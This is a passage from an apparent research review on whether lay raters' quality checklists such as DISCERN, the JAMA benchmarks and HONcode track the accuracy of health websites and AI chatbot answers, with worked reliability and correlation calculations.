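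Neither half of DISCERN consistently produces more disagreement between raters. In *Online Health Information Regarding Male Infertility*, two raters had an ICC of 0.83 on the first eight questions and 0.58 on the seven about treatment. *The Quality of Internet Websites for People Experiencing Psychosis* found better agreement on the treatment questions, but the confidence intervals for both halves were wide. A single coefficient for the whole form, such as the 0.87 between two evaluators in *Quality and reliability of clear aligner information on Brazilian orthodontists’ websites*, therefore doesn't show whether they agreed about the risks of treatment or mostly about aims and dates.

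### How many raters are enough?

If one lay rating is unreliable, a researcher can collect several and average them. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps. Let *r* be the reliability of one rater. Averaging *k* raters divides their part of the variation, 1 − *r*, by *k*:

reliability of the average = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the McMaster results, for example, the author item had an ICC of 0.465 for one rater in 2014. For two raters the formula gives 0.93 / 1.465, or 0.635, the figure Dobbins and colleagues report for the average.

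Solving for *k* shows that a reliability of 0.80, a common target, requires *k* = 4(1 − *r*)/*r* raters. The table applies this formula to the three groups in the 1999 DISCERN test, treating each group's weighted kappa as *r*, the reliability of one rater.

| Group | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-help group members | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 14 |
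| Information providers | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 6 |
| Expert panel | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 4 |

Fourteen self-help members are thus about as consistent as four panel experts. If each member took 20 minutes per questionnaire, as the Brazilian students did, rating one text would take more than four and a half hours in total. The resulting ranking would be fairly stable, since two separate panels of 14 would put a random pair of leaflets in the same order about 80% of the time.

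These numbers are approximate. Weighted kappa comes close to an ICC if the penalties are squared, but other penalties can give a different value. The confidence interval for the self-help members alone allows for 11 to 18 raters. The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent and similar in size.

Reliability also depends on the texts rated. It is the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from differences between the texts, so it falls when the texts are more alike, even if the raters are just as careful. If a set of chatbot answers had half the variance in quality of the 1999 leaflets, the reliability of one self-help member would drop from 0.23 to 0.13, and a panel would need 27 members to reach 0.80.

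### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Averaging largely cancels random errors because some are too high and others too low. But if a confident tone makes every rater score a text too high, averaging leaves that error in place, and the formula counts it as a property of the text. Suppose that, of the 0.23 for self-help members, only 0.13 reflects real quality and the other 0.10 comes from a shared impression unrelated to quality. With 14 raters, the individual part shrinks from 0.77 to 0.055, and quality accounts for 0.13 / 0.285, or about 46%, of the variation in the average, compared with 13% for a single rater. Adding more raters cannot raise this share above 0.13 / 0.23, or about 57%, even though the calculated reliability keeps rising towards 1.

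Some groups of raters share errors that other groups don't. In São Paulo, students in evening classes gave the text significantly higher scores than students in morning classes, and scores also differed between the two universities. Logullo and colleagues found no link between scores and age, sex or health literacy. If a panel came from a single class, that class's leniency or strictness would skew the average score, which could decide whether a text reaches a pass mark. Mixing the classes would reduce this bias.

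Training can also create shared errors. If a guidance document wrongly defined any link as a peer-reviewed source, raters trained to follow it would all make the same mistake, and their ICC might be higher than that of raters who each used their own judgement.

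## Do instrument scores track medical accuracy?

Few researchers have compared lay raters' scores with a reference standard. In *Website Quality Indicators for Consumers*, Griffiths and Christensen (2005) identified three earlier studies that compared DISCERN scores with scientific quality. Health professionals did the rating in all three, and two found an association. As far as Griffiths and Christensen knew, nobody had yet tested DISCERN against evidence-based guidelines using raters without technical expertise.

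### Three consumers and 24 depression sites

Griffiths and Christensen randomly chose 24 sites from a web directory on depression, three for each PageRank from 0 to 7. PageRank is a Google score based on how many pages link to a site and how important those pages are. The two researchers scored each site against 20 statements from an Oxford guideline on treating depression, such as "Antidepressants are not addictive", giving a point for every statement the site correctly endorsed. Two other health professionals and three consumers then rated the sites with DISCERN. The consumers had a history of depression but no professional experience in mental health or research.

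The consumers' average DISCERN total had a correlation of 0.62 with the guideline score, and the professionals' average had one of 0.80. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the consumers would put a random pair of sites in the same order as the guideline score about 71% of the time and the professionals about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Even with a correlation of 0.62, using the consumers' scores to divide the 24 sites into a better and a worse half would put about seven sites in the wrong half. Griffiths and Christensen warn of such misclassifications. They recommend DISCERN mainly to organisations that compile lists of good websites, because they doubt that many individuals would take the time to use it.

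With only 24 sites, the 95% confidence interval for the consumers' correlation runs from about 0.29 to 0.82. At the lower end, consumers would order only 59% of pairs of sites correctly. The professionals' correlation was higher, but the difference could be due to chance. A standard test for two correlations measured on the same sites gives a p-value of about 0.06.

The three consumers were also better prepared than most patients. They worked as paid research assistants and had the DISCERN handbook, so they were more like a company's annotators than someone reading a web page at home. But neither they nor the professionals had used DISCERN before, and Griffiths and Christensen note that experienced raters might do better.

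The choice of sites probably made the task easier, because many contained almost none of the guideline's advice. The average guideline score was 3.6 out of 20, with sites run by individuals averaging 1.5 and those run by organisations averaging 6.1. It is easier to tell a full account of treatment from a page that barely covers it than to choose between two detailed leaflets, one of which contains a mistake.

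Scores on some DISCERN questions correlated much more strongly with the guideline score than others. For consumers, the correlation ranged from 0.18 for question 5, on dates, to 0.68 for question 3, on relevance. The same two questions had the lowest and highest correlations for professionals, at 0.37 and 0.88. In both groups, question 3 alone had a slightly higher correlation than the total of all 15 questions, although the best of 15 results will tend to look good partly by luck. Question 3 also asks whether the treatment recommendations are realistic or appropriate. Professionals can use their medical knowledge to answer that, which may be why their correlation is so high.

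### Would better agreement help?

Disagreement between raters lowers a correlation, because random differences in the scores blur the relationship. Researchers can estimate what the correlation would be without this blurring:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the standard)

The correlations between pairs of consumers' scores were 0.78, 0.77 and 0.68, averaging 0.74. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three such raters has a reliability of about 0.90. The scores of the two researchers who applied the guideline correlated at 0.94, so their average has a reliability of about 0.97. Correcting the observed correlation of 0.62 for unreliability in both averages gives 0.62 / √(0.90 × 0.97), or about 0.67.

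The correction adds only 0.05 to the consumers' correlation. Even with an unlimited number of consumers like these three and a perfectly consistent guideline score, the consumers' DISCERN totals would explain less than half of the variation in guideline scores. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from differences in what the two scores measured. The same correction raises the professionals' correlation from 0.80 to about 0.85.

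A single consumer would do slightly worse than the panel, with an expected correlation of about 0.56. This is surprisingly high next to the weighted kappa of 0.23 among self-help group members in the 1999 test of DISCERN, but the two figures measure different things. The 1999 figure is for the overall rating rather than the total score, and kappa, unlike correlation, falls when one rater is more generous than another. The wide range of depression sites would also have made agreement easier.

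### Simpler signals

In this study, DISCERN did not clearly track the guideline score better than quicker checks, although it takes time and some training to use. The consumers' DISCERN total had a correlation of 0.62 with the guideline score, and PageRank, which takes seconds to look up, had a correlation of 0.59. The six sites with an editorial board averaged 7.7 guideline points and the others 2.2, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.62. Sites that involved a health professional averaged 7.2 points and the others 1.4, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.73.

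These comparisons make the simple features look somewhat better than they are. Griffiths and Christensen tested many of them, so a few could look strong by chance, and they recorded both the features and the guideline scores themselves. The DISCERN result is more trustworthy because the DISCERN raters had not assigned the guideline scores.

*Automated Assessment of the Quality of Depression Websites* (Griffiths, Tang and colleagues, 2005) tested PageRank again on 30 new depression sites. Its correlation with the same 20-item guideline score fell to 0.23, which was not statistically significant. The correlation rose to 0.61 when the researchers excluded the six sites with a PageRank of 0, but people choosing websites still come across such sites, and PageRank gives no useful guide to their quality.

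The team also wrote a program to rate the sites automatically. It compared pages that people had already judged relevant and of high quality with a much larger set of other pages, picked out words and phrases that were more common in the good ones, and gave each term a weight. It scored a new site by how prominently these terms appeared and on how many pages. Griffiths and colleagues made the list of terms just long enough to include the name of every depression treatment that their earlier evidence review had found effective.

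The program's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the guideline scores, higher than the three consumers had reached on the earlier set of sites. But the program could not detect whether a sentence was true. A page saying that exercise and cognitive behaviour therapy are useless for depression would still have earned credit for naming them. Counting treatment names worked well because few real pages say that, and because the guideline score depends heavily on which treatments a site discusses.

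### Authors, dates and seals

Other researchers tested features that readers can check without a long questionnaire. Their results are relevant to an assumption behind many instruments, that answers with these signs of care tend to be more accurate.

Kunst, Groot and colleagues (2002), in *Accuracy of information on apparently credible websites*, examined 121 sites on five topics (chronic lung disease, ankle sprain, emergency contraception, heavy periods and female sterilisation). They recorded whether each site gave its source, showed a date and graded the strength of its evidence, and compared its content with published guidelines. Only 28 sites contained more than two-thirds of the guideline statements, and 50 contained less than a third.

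Sites with the three features tended to contain more of the guideline, but Kunst and colleagues describe the correlations as slight or at best moderate. Checking for a clear source had little chance to be useful, since 113 of the 121 sites had one. Only 22 sites graded their evidence, so a reader who insisted on grading would have rejected most sites.

Fallis and Frické (2002), in *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet*, sorted 100 pages about treating fever in children into "more accurate" and "less accurate". The more accurate pages were more likely to have the HONcode seal, an organisational web domain and a copyright notice. Pages were not more accurate if they named an author or if the author had medical credentials, and they were not less accurate if they were out of date or carried advertising.

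The copyright result is odd, since copyright has nothing to do with fever. Publishers that employ an editor may be more likely to add a notice. If so, the notice would stop being informative once careless publishers added one too. The result may also have been a coincidence, because anyone who tests many features can expect a few to pass by luck.

*Consumer health information on the Internet about carpal tunnel syndrome* (Frické, Fallis and colleagues, 2005) compared 29 features of 116 sites with orthopaedic surgeons' judgments of accuracy and completeness. Even if none of the features were related to those judgments, one or two would still be expected to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. Griffiths and colleagues cite this study as a second sign that PageRank is related to quality, though only moderately.

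Results conflict on whether a health professional's involvement predicts accuracy. Depression sites with a professional involved scored far higher than those without, but medical credentials were not linked to higher scores on the fever pages. The two standards may explain some of the difference. Most of the depression sites with no professional involved had very little of the guideline's content, while a parent or journalist can easily copy correct advice about fever from a reputable leaflet.

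### Finding 18 inaccurate pages among 343

The largest set of pages comes from a 2008 survey in the journal *Cancer*. The researchers entered 15 breast cancer queries into five search engines and collected 343 different pages. They checked each page for 15 common quality criteria, and two clinicians independently looked for inaccurate statements. The clinicians found 41 inaccurate statements on 18 pages, or 5.2% of the pages. No criterion or combination of criteria reliably identified the inaccurate pages.

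Pages that met more criteria were slightly less likely to contain an error. The correlation was −0.128, which is unlikely to be due to chance but explains only 1.6% of the variation. The correlation understates the difference between good and bad pages, because a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome is small when one of the two answers is rare.

The size of the difference can be recovered from the correlation *r* and the share of inaccurate pages *p*:

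difference in standard deviations = *r* / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²))

With *r* = 0.128 (ignoring the minus sign) and *p* = 0.052, the inaccurate pages scored about 0.58 standard deviations lower than the accurate ones, which is a moderate difference. If half of the pages had been inaccurate and the difference had been the same, the correlation would have been about −0.28. The estimate is imprecise because so few pages were inaccurate. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.23 to −0.02, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.1 to 1.1 standard deviations.

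Even a moderate difference is of little use to a reader who has to decide which pages to trust. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve and a cautious reader rejects the worst-scoring fifth of the pages:

| | Inaccurate | Accurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 7 | 62 | 69 |
| Accepted | 11 | 263 | 274 |
| Total | 18 | 325 | 343 |

The criteria caught roughly twice as many inaccurate pages as rejecting 69 pages at random, which would have caught three or four. But nine in ten of the rejected pages were accurate, and most of the inaccurate pages were accepted. Using the criteria lowers the chance that an accepted page contains an error only from 5.2% to 4.0%. To catch 16 of the 18 inaccurate pages, the reader would have to reject about three-quarters of all the pages.

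The topic of a page was a much better guide. The odds of an inaccuracy were 15.6 times as high on pages that covered complementary and alternative medicine as on pages that didn't. A lay reader can usually see that a page discusses herbs or homeopathy, even without knowing what is wrong with it. None of the instruments include this warning sign, as they are meant to work for any medical topic.

### Missing advice and false advice

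DISCERN scores tracked the depression guideline scores fairly well, but the checklist could not identify errors about breast cancer. This may be because the researchers measured different things. The depression guideline score measures coverage, so a site scores higher if it includes more of the 20 statements, whereas the clinicians in the breast cancer survey counted false statements.

The difference is easy to miss because researchers have used "accuracy" to mean both correctness and completeness. Kunst and colleagues have "accuracy" in their title, but they measured completeness, as the share of guideline statements that a site included. Fallis and Frické checked both accuracy and completeness, then used the combined results to divide pages into more and less accurate groups.

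One item on the depression list is that patients should not stop taking antidepressants suddenly. A site that tells readers to stop overnight gets no point for this item, the same as a site that doesn't mention stopping, although its advice could make readers ill. A site also loses no points for recommending a useless treatment that is not on the list.

DISCERN scores should track coverage reasonably well, because a fuller text has more chances to score on benefits, risks and alternatives. But a false statement doesn't necessarily lower the score, as in the simvastatin example.

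A 2002 survey of 15 Australian depression websites provides some direct support for this explanation. Two researchers rated each site with DISCERN and against the 20-item guideline list. They also counted how many treatments each site recommended without good evidence, from a list of 26 that included colour therapy, ginseng and chocolate. DISCERN totals correlated at 0.92 with the guideline score (95% interval roughly 0.77 to 0.97) but at only 0.12 with the number of unsupported treatments (roughly −0.42 to 0.60). The intervals do not overlap, despite the small sample.

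The comparison isn't entirely fair. No site recommended more than three unsupported treatments, which left DISCERN little variation to detect. The same two people made all the ratings, so a good general impression of a site could have raised both its DISCERN total and its guideline score. Recommending a treatment without good evidence also isn't quite the same as making a false statement. The most common unsupported recommendation was supportive counselling, which does less harm than, say, advice to stop taking antidepressants.

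Coverage cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Quality of web based information on treatment of depression* (Griffiths and Christensen, 2000) scored 21 popular sites against a treatment guideline, and they averaged only 4.7 points out of 43. It also scored the sites on accountability, using the JAMA benchmarks. These accountability scores did not correlate with any of the study's measures of content, as they should have if scores always followed coverage.

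The choice of instrument also matters. DISCERN's total partly measures coverage, because seven of its questions are about treatments. A page can meet all the JAMA benchmarks with a single paragraph of medical content. This would explain why DISCERN scores tracked agreement with the depression guideline and the accountability score did not. It would also fit the weak correlations Kunst and colleagues found.

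*Efficacy of Quality Criteria to Identify Potentially Harmful Information* (2004) scored 150 herbal medicine websites on 15 quality criteria and checked them for harmful statements and omissions, so the scores can be tested against each separately. The sites came from searches for ginseng and cancer, ginkgo and memory loss, and St John's wort and depression. Clinically trained reviewers recorded statements that could cause physical harm, such as a recommendation to exceed the safe dose or to take St John's wort with a drug it interacts with. They also recorded missing warnings, interactions, contraindications and side effects.

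Harmful statements appeared on 38 sites (25%), so the rarity of errors cannot explain the criteria's poor performance here, though it might for breast cancer. A named author appeared on 29% of the harmful sites and 27% of the others, and references appeared on 37% and 36%. Clear sources were more common on the harmful sites (82% against 62%), and so was an editorial review process (13% against 4%). But the team ran 44 tests, so about two results this strong would be expected by chance.

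The same criteria also failed to identify sites with missing information, but this is weak evidence against the coverage explanation because 145 of the 150 sites had left out something important. With only five complete sites for comparison, the test could hardly have found a difference. The reviewers also recorded only whether each kind of information was missing, not how much of the total advice a site contained.

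Researchers have also more recently scored signs of credibility separately from medical content. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy, Credibility, and Readability of Statin-Related Websites*, Ling, de Pieri and colleagues (2024) rated the top 20 Google results on statins. Their credibility checklist has 13 items, including peer-reviewed references, the author's qualifications and a recent update. Their "accuracy" checklist has 20 topics, each worth up to two points.

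The sites averaged 14.35 out of 40 for accuracy. They lost points only for missing or incomplete information, and none contradicted the checklist. Ling and colleagues found no significant correlation between credibility and accuracy. The individual scores they published give a correlation of about 0.19, but with only 20 sites, the true value could be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.59. The eight sites with the HONcode seal averaged 16 points for accuracy and the other 12 averaged 13.25, a difference that could be due to chance.

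Only seven of the 20 sites had complete information on drug interactions, so the man with simvastatin and clarithromycin could have read several error-free pages about statins without learning that he must not combine the two drugs.

Certificates do not seem to reliably indicate how complete a site is either. *Completeness and Accuracy of Emergency Medical Information on the Web*, a 2008 update of an earlier survey, found no significant correlation between a site's credentialing and its completeness. The coefficient was negative (−0.385), but the sample included only 12 sites.

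The table sets out the main results by what the standard measured.

| Texts | Score tested | What the standard counted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 depression sites (Griffiths and Christensen, 2005) | DISCERN, rated by consumers | Coverage | 0.62 |
| 15 Australian depression sites | DISCERN, rated by researchers | Coverage | 0.92 |
| 21 depression sites (Griffiths and Christensen, 2000) | Accountability criteria | Coverage | None found |
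| 121 sites on five topics (Kunst and colleagues) | Source, date and grading of evidence | Coverage | Slight to moderate |
| 20 statin sites (Ling and colleagues) | Credibility checklist | Coverage | 0.19 |
| 15 Australian depression sites | DISCERN, rated by researchers | Unsupported treatments | 0.12 |
| 150 herbal medicine sites | 15 quality criteria | Harmful statements | None found |
| 343 breast cancer pages | 15 quality criteria | False statements | −0.13 |

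The only strong correlations are between DISCERN and coverage. This fits the explanation, but the explanation was made to fit these results, and the studies also differ in other ways. The depression directory included obscure personal sites, while the breast cancer pages came from popular search engines, which may have left out much of the worst material. A narrower range of quality would weaken any correlation. None of these studies had lay raters use DISCERN on texts with a known number of false statements, which would be the most useful test for judging medical answers.

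Scores can also depend on a text's style. Josey, Gaid and colleagues (2023), in *The Quality, Readability, and Accuracy of the Information on Google*, used QUEST to rate 82 web pages about cannabis and driving. Government pages had the lowest average of any category, at 10.0 out of 28. Many stated the law firmly and without references, and pages lose points on QUEST for both a one-sided tone and missing research. A page can state a legal limit accurately without citing a clinical trial, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the information is bad.

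Most pages were accurate on the topics they discussed, from 97% of those covering how common driving under the influence of cannabis is to 71% of those covering how the police detect it. Josey and colleagues were more worried about missing information. Of the 79 pages they checked for accuracy, 38 had mixed, inaccurate or no information on the risk of a collision. The researchers do not report a correlation between QUEST scores and accuracy, so their results do not show whether higher-scoring pages were more often correct.

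### Judging without a questionnaire

Poor results for an instrument would matter less if readers could judge accuracy well without one. The depression study offers some evidence that they can. Griffiths and Christensen asked the three consumers whether each site was trustworthy. The 15 sites that the first consumer trusted averaged 5.4 guideline points, and the other nine averaged 0.6. The second consumer's trusted sites averaged 6.7 points, against 2.3 for the rest. The third consumer's trusted sites also scored higher, but the gap (4.8 against 2.2) could be due to chance.

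The consumers did not seem to be choosing by appearance, since the sites they found attractive had about the same guideline scores as those they found plain. However, they were also using DISCERN on the same sites, which may have influenced their opinions. The guideline scores again measured coverage, and a person with experience of depression may be quite good at noticing that a website says little about treatment.

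High-school students did much worse with a subject that many websites got wrong. For *The Impact of Inaccurate Internet Health Information*, Kortum, Edwards and Richards-Kortum (2008) recruited 34 students from a selective science school in Houston. Each student searched Google for "vaccine safety" and "vaccine danger" and then answered a question about whether the sites contained accurate health information. The researchers classed a site as inaccurate if it argued that vaccines are inherently dangerous. By this rule, 22 of the 40 links were inaccurate, including 18 of the 20 for "vaccine danger".

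Twenty students (59%) thought the sites were accurate on the whole, nine thought they were inaccurate, and five said accuracy was mixed. When the students wrote down what they had learned, 18 included false statements. Of the 41 checkable claims in their answers, 24 were wrong, including the claim that vaccines can cause diabetes.

The question was a poor test of whether students could tell good sites from bad ones, because they gave a single verdict on both sets of results. A student might have recognised several bad sites and still answered that most of the information was accurate. The false statements are stronger evidence of a problem, since they show that many students had accepted specific errors. Kortum and colleagues did not give the students an instrument, so their study cannot show whether DISCERN or a shorter checklist would have helped.

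Within a week, 31 of the students watched a 27-minute film that corrected common misconceptions about vaccines. They then wrote down what they had learned, and only two of the 49 checkable facts were wrong. There was no comparison group, and the students were partly repeating what they had just heard. But the film explained which claims were false and why, which none of the instruments can do.

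## Do criteria written for leaflets and websites suit chatbot answers?

The websites in the earlier studies came from many publishers, some careful and some not, so a feature such as an editorial board could help to tell them apart. Answers from one chatbot come from the same company and often from the same model. A criterion can help a lay evaluator choose between two such answers only if the answers differ on it and that difference is related to accuracy.

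### Authors, owners and dates

In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026) entered 11 common searches about a wrist injury into four chatbots in August 2026. All 11 answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0 out of 4 on the JAMA benchmarks (authorship, references, ownership and dates), although only four contained inaccurate or misleading statements. All 11 answers from Perplexity scored 1, because each linked to sources. Since each of these two chatbots got the same score on every answer, even a careful rater could not use the benchmarks to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

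All of a chatbot's answers have the same owner and the same author, whether that means the model or the company. Depression websites with an editorial board had much better coverage than those without one. But if a chatbot company employs a panel of doctors, that is true whether the chatbot gives the dangerous answer about simvastatin or the correct one. These features might help someone choose a chatbot, but not judge a single answer.

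Dates are also a poor fit for chatbot answers, because a chatbot writes its answer when the user asks, while the evidence in it may be years old. The chatbot's name doesn't reliably show how current the evidence is either, because the same name can refer to different underlying models over time, as *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* points out. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, suggest that systems should record when they generated an answer, how recent their knowledge is and what has changed since.

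Raters also have to decide how to score a question that doesn't fit chatbot answers. The two orthopaedic physicians in Ying and colleagues' study gave all 44 answers the lowest score on DISCERN's question about dates. In *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses*, a study of answers about fasting with chronic kidney disease, ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged about 3 out of 5 on the same question, although neither could indicate how recent its information was. The scores probably differ because the raters read the question differently, not because of the answers themselves.

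A question that is useful for rating websites can fail to distinguish between chatbot answers. When consumers rated depression websites, DISCERN's question on relevance had the strongest link with the guideline score. But all 44 answers about the wrist injury got a 5 for relevance. Eight of the 20 yes-or-no items in EQIP, another instrument the physicians used, also had the same result for every answer.

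### Balance and uncertainty

Balance and acknowledgement of uncertainty can vary from answer to answer, but a model can appear to offer both through wording alone. In the kidney disease study, the two chatbots averaged 4.5 and 4.3 for balance, and 4.2 and 4.4 for referring to areas of uncertainty. Adding "research in this area is still developing" to the false reply about simvastatin would make it sound more cautious without making it any less dangerous.

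An even-handed tone can be a fault. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (Eickhoff, 2026) gives the example of a newly diagnosed patient who asks a chatbot which alternative clinics can successfully treat cancer. A reply that described chemotherapy and unproven clinics in the same neutral terms would look balanced but mislead the patient about the evidence. A lay rater can see that the two options get equal space, but needs medical knowledge to judge whether they deserve it.

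An answer also has to express uncertainty about the right things. Some of the misleading answers about the wrist presented an MRI scan as definitive confirmation of the injury. Ying and colleagues cite a review in which 49% of people aged 70 or older had abnormalities in this part of the wrist without symptoms. The answers therefore needed to say that an abnormal scan may have nothing to do with the pain. A general reminder to see a doctor would not have made this clear, though it might have earned a point on instruments that reward support for professional care.

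### Do the references exist?

References look more promising because they differ between answers and readers can check them. Peng and Feng separate three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's situation. Instruments such as the JAMA benchmarks measure only whether a source is given.

In a *BMJ Open* audit, Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025. They also asked for lists of ten scientific references. According to Eickhoff, the median completeness score was 40%, and none of the 25 lists was fully accurate. The errors included wrong authors, broken links and papers that did not exist.

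The audit is a limited guide to today's chatbots because it tested old models with questions designed to push them towards misinformation. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists the models as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2. The researchers rated half of the answers problematic, but BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports their warning that the way they designed the questions may have overstated the problem. It may also have affected the references, since there are few real studies to cite for a false claim.

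Newer models invent fewer references, at least when they can search the web. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) turned 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines into questions. Five medical students each put all 70 to ChatGPT-5 with web search available. Of the 2,736 references they received, 7.1% were fabricated, a category that included studies not indexed in the medical database PubMed. Only 49% were correct in all seven details the students checked, and 28 of the 350 answers (8%) had an entirely correct reference list.

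That 8% is consistent with the older result of no correct lists out of 25. If each list had an 8% chance of being perfect, a set of 25 would contain no perfect list about one time in eight. But perfection is a strict standard, since the most common error was a wrong PubMed number, which matters little to a patient who can find the paper by its title.

The rate of fabricated or irrelevant references varies widely between chatbots. In August 2025, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy asked nine chatbots six questions about surgery, with and without the request "Please provide references" (*Trust, truth and transparency*, 2026). Five produced none, but the rate was 25% for DeepSeek DeepThink and 34% for Grok 3. Some of the fabrications had plausible titles or web addresses that appeared to belong to the Mayo Clinic, which a lay rater would probably count as a good sign.

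Four of the nine chatbots gave references only when the user asked for them. Adding three words to the question could therefore raise the score one of these chatbots received for its sources without changing its medical advice.

Counting references can also reward chatbots for inventing them. Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) put 20 questions about the skin condition rosacea to ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with web search switched off, then asked each model for its sources. Claude gave no specific references for 14 of the questions. The other two models always gave some, but depending on the question, 18% to 50% of ChatGPT's references and 10% to 58% of DeepSeek's did not exist. A rater who only checked for a reference list would prefer ChatGPT and DeepSeek, even though they invented more references than Claude.

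### Do the references support the answer?

A real reference may still not support the chatbot's claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 test of seven models by Wu and colleagues, in which the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the answers. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The paper also describes work by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who looked inside a model that retrieves documents before answering. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

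A model can attach a reference to a sentence without having used the source. This undermines the usual reason for trusting references, which is that an author who cites sources has probably taken care over the facts.

The most direct test of website criteria on AI answers used Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026. They scored the pages each overview cited with the JAMA benchmarks and two HONcode criteria. They also checked whether the cited pages supported the overview's statements, and graded the overviews against rubrics physicians had written for each question.

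Cited pages supported an estimated 57% of the statements they were cited for (95% interval 45% to 69%). When a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, one overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. The overviews received 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness.

None of the features that a reader could check predicted these grades well. The correlation with the combined score for accuracy and completeness was −0.05 for the JAMA benchmarks, 0.10 for the HONcode criteria and 0.01 for the share of supported statements. With a correlation of 0.10, a random pair of answers would be ranked in the right order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Overviews without sources scored about as well as the others (40% against 39%).

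These correlations may be somewhat too low. Software did all the scoring, and its mistakes would weaken any measured relationship. Overviews that cited sources cited more than eight on average, and averaging the scores of that many pages removes much of the difference between overviews. Still, the sample is so large that a strong relationship would have been hard to miss.

Despite this result, checking a single source can expose a dangerous error, as it would in the simvastatin example. The share of supported statements can be a poor measure of a whole answer because an unsupported statement may be true.

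Checking whether the source is reputable may not help raters tell good answers from bad ones either. In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026), over 75% of the 615 sources that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro cited for 100 health questions came from established institutions, a category broad enough to include Wikipedia as well as the Mayo Clinic and the NHS. If most responses cite such sources, the citations give raters little help in spotting wrong answers.

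### When all the answers are similar

Even a criterion that works well on websites will usually work less well on a set of texts that are similar to one another. Statisticians call this range restriction. Height predicts success at basketball in the general population, but predicts it much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

The consumers' DISCERN totals for depression websites correlated with the guideline score at 0.62. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1, a site with a guideline score one point higher gets a DISCERN total 0.62 points higher on average. The variation in the totals that is unrelated to the guideline score has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.62²), or 0.785.

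Now suppose that answers from one chatbot vary only 30% as much in quality as the websites did, and that raters respond to quality exactly as before. Differences in quality now add 0.62 × 0.3 = 0.186 to the spread of the ratings, while the unrelated variation is still 0.785:

correlation = 0.186 / √(0.186² + 0.785²) = 0.23

The raters are no worse at their task, but there is less variation for them to detect. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of variation, along with the share of random pairs that the ratings would rank correctly if the scores are roughly bell-shaped.

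| Variation in quality, compared with the websites | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.62 | 71% |
| 70% | 0.48 | 66% |
| 50% | 0.37 | 62% |
| 30% | 0.23 | 57% |
| 10% | 0.08 | 53% |

The 30% figure is an assumption, though scores for chatbot answers do tend to be close together. In the wrist study, DISCERN totals ranged from 35 to 44 for Perplexity and from 33 to 51 for Copilot, on a scale from 16 to 80. But similar scores don't prove similar quality, because DISCERN may have missed real differences.

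The unrelated variation could also shrink, because answers from one chatbot share a layout and a tone, leaving raters fewer superficial differences to react to. If that halved the unrelated variation, the correlation at 30% would be 0.43 instead of 0.23. Range restriction also matters less when comparing a strong model with a weak one, because their answers differ more.

### Chatbots scored with DISCERN

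Researchers have nevertheless applied DISCERN to chatbots many times. Uçar and colleagues describe a review of 42 such studies, in which 49 of 86 tests produced answers of "good" quality or better. Only ten of those 49 were readable below college level. Cruvinel and colleagues note that DISCERN still has no officially validated version for generative AI.

A high DISCERN score did not go with accuracy in the wrist study, where clinical experts reviewed the medical content separately:

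| Chatbot | Median DISCERN total | Inaccurate or misleading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 40 | 4 of 11 |
| Perplexity | 38 | 0 of 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 4 of 11 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 35 | 0 of 11 |

Copilot had the highest median DISCERN total and ChatGPT the lowest, yet four of Copilot's answers were inaccurate or misleading and none of ChatGPT's were. With only 11 answers per chatbot, chance could explain this difference in errors, as well as the differences in DISCERN totals between any two chatbots. DISCERN is also designed for information about treatment, so it is less suited to answers to searches such as "tfcc anatomy".

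In the rosacea study, by contrast, the chatbots ranked in the same order on DISCERN and on accuracy. Uçar and colleagues used a modified DISCERN that keeps only the first eight questions, leaving out those about treatments. Claude averaged 25.6 out of 40, ChatGPT 31.5 and DeepSeek 32.0. Their accuracy scores, out of 5, were 3.90, 4.35 and 4.40.

However, the same dermatologist gave both sets of scores. She did not know which model had written each answer, but an error she noticed could have lowered her opinion of the answer's balance as well as its accuracy. A lay rater would not have had her medical knowledge. The agreement is also between three averages, and the study does not report whether the more accurate of two answers from the same model tended to have the higher DISCERN score.

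Physicians did the DISCERN ratings in both studies. The results therefore show how DISCERN performs when raters can already recognise medical errors, although it was designed for people who can't.

### Instruments made for AI answers

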